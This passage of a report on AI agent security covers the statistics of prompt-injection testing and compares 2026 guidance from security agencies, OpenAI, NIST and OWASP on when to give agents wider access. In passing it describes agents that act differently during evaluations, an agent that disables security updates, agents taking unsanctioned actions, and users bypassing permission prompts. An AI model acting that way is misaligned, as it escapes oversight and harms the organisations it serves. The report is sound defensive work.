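Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the limit. Published limits are sometimes a little higher because researchers use a more cautious formula. For example, Shavit gives 1.6% for zero in 242 runs, whereas dividing three by 242 gives 1.2%.

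An attacker's chances are the same problem seen from the other side. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, as the average attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 did in the competition. The chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A rate that sounds negligible therefore gives the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can easily send 200 emails or open 200 tickets unless the company notices and blocks them.

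If the true rate were 7.2%, which the 40 clean runs can't rule out, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes 598 clean runs. To be confident that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the team would need about 11,700 clean runs. Few companies will ever do that many, which would cost much more than an enforced control, and the model would probably change before they finished.

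### Why attempts may not be independent

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. Real attempts are often correlated, and the correlation can be positive or negative.

An attack that fails once is often more likely than average to fail again, because the model is good at resisting that text or task. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 that fit this pattern. The comparison below assumes that every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of succeeding.

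| Attempts | Success rate if independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

CAISI's tests show the same effect. If every attempt at each of the five injection tasks had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The measured average success rate after 25 attempts was 80%, because it was much harder to make the agent do some tasks than others.

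An average can hide this kind of difference. If half of an agent's tasks are completely safe and the other half have a 1% chance of failure per attempt, the average is 0.5%. An attacker who makes 200 attempts at one randomly chosen task has about a 43% chance of success, not the 63% calculated from the average. An attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable has about an 87% chance.

Attackers also learn as they go, so their later attempts are more dangerous. In the competition, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for most of the time, but against several models they rose more steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants were reusing a method that had worked. But the company can also learn from early attempts, and if it blocks an account after the first suspicious ticket, the attacker may never get a second attempt.

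When a company runs ten tickets four times each in its own exercise, the 40 runs are not 40 separate pieces of evidence. If the agent always treats the same ticket the same way, they amount to only ten, and the highest injection success rate consistent with the results rises from about 7% to 26%. The team will learn more from 40 different tickets, written by several people and aimed at different tasks.

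## What official guidance asks for before an agent gets more reach

A company can use a seeded exercise to measure how often an agent fails, but it still has to decide whether the result justifies giving the agent more data, more tools or less supervision. Two guides from 2026 deal with that decision. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. OpenAI's guide for security managers followed in August. The guides recommend many of the same controls but differ on how much reach a company should eventually give an agent.

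### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups.

| Risk | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the old answer |
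| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Agents keep passing an unclear task to each other until the system is overloaded, and errors spread between them |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can work out which one caused it |

The risk groups overlap. The procurement agent had too much access, which is a privilege risk, but other agents also relied on its output and trusted its actions without checking them, which is a structural risk.

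The agent's influence therefore grew even though nobody had given it new permissions. A mistake that would have affected one purchase in the first week could disrupt several other agents six months later. A company that reviews an agent only when its permissions change would miss this, so the review should also cover who and what depends on its output.

### Phased deployment

The agencies recommend starting with little access and autonomy and increasing both in stages. At first, the company might keep the agent in a sandbox or let it use only a few functions of another system. People continue to oversee the agent as it becomes more independent. The company keeps evaluating it and uses the results to decide when to expand its scope or take access away. The agent must not be able to move from low-risk to higher-risk work by itself.

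The company should decide in advance which failures would make it reduce the agent's access. Once employees depend on an agent, managers will be reluctant to restrict it.

The agencies want companies to use evaluations to decide when to expand an agent's reach, and this is the weak point of the plan. They warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, and that the tests only partly reflect real use. In their view, these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They also say agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

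The warning is fair for tests of a model's behaviour but overstated for tests of enforced controls. A company can reliably check whether its payment system refuses an expired credential, even if it cannot predict what the model will request. Decisions to expand an agent's reach should therefore rest mainly on controls the company can test this way.

### Effective blast radius

OpenAI uses three terms to compare how much harm different agents could do. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, do or send data to. Its effective blast radius is the damage it could still do with the company's controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is needed.

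OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. This agent has broad reach because it may be able to read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. Requiring approval for each message limits what the agent can send, but it can still read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

Suppose the company has 20,000 customer records. The table shows how the estimate changes as the company adds controls.

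| Controls | Effective blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent leaks all 20,000 records | The same |
| An employee approves each email | The agent leaks the records by another route, such as a web request | The same |
| The agent can also open only the assigned customer's record, and has no other way to send data out | An employee approves a reply that reveals too much about one customer | An unsent draft |

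In the second row, approval does little to reduce the worst case. The largest improvement comes from following OpenAI's recommendation to restrict both what the agent reads and where it can send data.

This estimate is useful because a manager can make it without knowing how well the model resists injections. But its accuracy depends on how well the company knows the routes from the agent to other systems. Cline's maintainers would probably have estimated a small blast radius for their issue agent, which could not change code. They would have been wrong if they had overlooked the cache it shared with the publishing workflow.

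### OpenAI's conditions for expansion

OpenAI's checklist for security managers includes five things that a company should have before it gives an agent more reach.

1. **An inventory.** It records each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.
2. **An estimate of the remaining harm.** This is the effective blast radius, including which actions the agent can complete alone and how hard they are to reverse.
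3. **Written abuse scenarios.** Before increasing an agent's reach, the company documents how the agent could plausibly fail or be misused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. OpenAI calls this an "expansion gate".
4. **Tested safeguards.** The tests include malicious instructions in the content the agent retrieves, and inappropriate tool calls. They must show that the controls prevent harm.
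5. **A way to intervene.** The security team can see who authorised an action and what changed, stop the agent and revoke its access. The company also writes down who responds and what must happen before the agent restarts.

Suppose the company wants the customer-case agent to send replies without approval. In one abuse scenario, a customer's message asks for somebody else's details. The team would plant such a message, confirm that the agent cannot open the other person's record, and then practise stopping the agent halfway through a reply.

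Some companies will not be able to run all of these tests themselves. If a provider operates the agent's platform, the customer may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence the provider can supply. They should do this before expanding the agent's access, while they can still choose another provider or keep that access narrow.

### Low-risk tasks or wider access

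The agencies say in their introduction that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency among the six, repeats the low-risk limit on its web page for the guidance. OpenAI instead says companies can consider expanding an agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that its limits work.

Taken literally, the agencies' limit would probably let Dana's invoice agent match invoices to orders but not pay them, because payments can be hard to reverse. In OpenAI's version of the example, the agent processes routine invoices and escalates new commitments.

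The agencies' main reason is that standards, security tools and evaluation methods for agents are immature. They expect the risks to become harder to predict and contain as agents gain authority. Until the standards, tools and methods mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They were also writing partly for governments and critical infrastructure operators, where a failure can harm people who never chose to rely on an agent. They suggest considering whether a repetitive process could be reduced or dropped instead of automated, which is often the safest choice.

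OpenAI is more worried about controls that get in the way of legitimate work. In its guide, it argues that such controls discourage adoption or push employees towards less supervised tools. The guide gives no data, but many Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or switched off prompts, which gives the argument some support.

OpenAI also sells agents, so it benefits when customers use them more widely. It says whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, so the customer may bear much of the consequences of expanding the agent's reach too soon. This is a good reason to be cautious about OpenAI's view of when to expand, but a weaker reason to doubt the controls, because the agencies recommend most of them too.

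The agencies are less strict elsewhere in their guidance. In the conclusion, they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. They also recommend temporary credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent confined to low-risk work would rarely take. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, warns against broad or unrestricted access in its announcement but does not mention the low-risk limit.

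The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another of the six, has since published advice that covers riskier uses. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. The NCSC tells companies to first work out how much autonomy a system needs. For higher-risk deployments, it recommends robust sandboxes and access only to the resources a task requires. It also says companies should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

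The low-risk limit is a sensible default for a company that has not tested its controls. As a permanent rule, it would exclude much of the useful work agents do, including many coding jobs in private repositories. OpenAI's approach is better for a company that can show that an enforced control stops each serious effect it has identified.

### NIST's public comments and the OWASP list

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public about threats to agents, ways to reduce them and how the government could help. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) summarises the replies. Commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats and that concerns about them are holding back adoption. They also agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting. Among other things,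 they asked the government for guidance on implementation, help with sharing information and work on standards.

This is useful evidence of what organisations want, but agreement among commenters does not show that a particular control works.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is more useful for writing abuse scenarios. OWASP (2025), an open community of security specialists, compiled it over more than a year with input from over 100 contributors. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists agent goal hijacking, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents among the categories. The list also includes the exploitation of people's trust in an agent, which a purely technical review could easily miss.

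The list also introduces "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, because two agents may have the same permission to send email, but one that must wait for an employee to start each task has less agency. A company can therefore reduce risk by limiting autonomy, without changing credentials.

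### Later documents from US agencies

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

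Two of the practices apply directly to expanding an agent's access. Organisations should test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, and should verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. They should also expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently, so an untested boundary is a poor basis for giving an agent more access.

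The document is less directly relevant to prompt injection. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, which excludes actions caused primarily by an injected instruction. Many of the same controls would still help against injection.

NIST also plans versions of its security control catalogue, SP 800-53, for single agents and for systems of several agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

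### Which documents bind anyone

None of these documents by itself legally requires a private company to do anything.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | General advice, which the agencies say is not legal advice |
| OpenAI's guide | A supplier's advice to companies |
| NIST AI 800-5 | A summary of public comments |
| OWASP list | A community list of risks |
| NCSC's August advice | Interim advice that formal guidance will replace |
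| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Expressly voluntary |
| NIST's classification of attacks | A draft open for comment |

The NCSC also pointed companies to ETSI EN 304 223, an international standard on AI security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A published standard has more authority than a blog post, but usually becomes compulsory only through a law or contract. A customer could also write parts of the OWASP list or OpenAI's checklist into a contract. Existing law, such as data-protection law, applies whether or not a company follows this guidance.

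### Recommendations that a company can test

Some recommendations are specific enough for a company to check whether it has met them, but others depend on terms the company must define.

| Recommendation | How to test it | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any agent or key missing from the registry (agencies) | Try an unregistered key | Who belongs in the registry |
| Give agents no write access to logs (agencies) | Try to change a log from the agent's environment | Very little |
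| Require approval for high-impact actions (agencies) | Request one without approval | Which actions are high-impact |
| Verify that responders can stop the agent (OpenAI) | Run a drill | How quickly they must stop it |
| Use agents only for low-risk tasks (agencies) | No test given | What counts as low-risk |
| Expand as evidence accumulates (OpenAI) | No single test given | How much evidence is enough |

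Neither the agencies nor OpenAI set a maximum attack success rate, a minimum number of tests or a length of time for each stage. The NCSC comes closest to a general rule for stopping when it says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the company cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. But nobody can fully predict a model's choices, so the company still has to decide how well it must understand them.

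Some industry groups prefer this flexibility. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the trade group TechNet warned NIST against premature or overly prescriptive requirements, and that two banking groups wanted voluntary guidance with practical examples. They have a point, because one failure rate would not suit both an agent that sorts public bug reports and one that handles medical records. But without any maximum failure rate, a manager under pressure to expand an agent's access can treat almost any test result as sufficient.

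A company can avoid this by setting its own thresholds before testing begins. For the customer-case agent, they might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the assigned case | The system refuses every test request for another customer's record | Not applicable, so any failure pauses the agent |
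| 2 | Draft replies for an employee to send | No harmful drafts in 300 varied injection tests, and a successful shutdown drill | It opens another customer's record |
| 3 | Send routine replies to the customer's address on file | No further stage planned | It sends a harmful reply or uses another address |

The 300 tests are an example, and the right number depends on how much harm a failure could do. Even if all 300 pass, the failure rate could be about 1%, which may be acceptable for questions about opening hours. An employee should keep approving each reply that contains medical or financial details.
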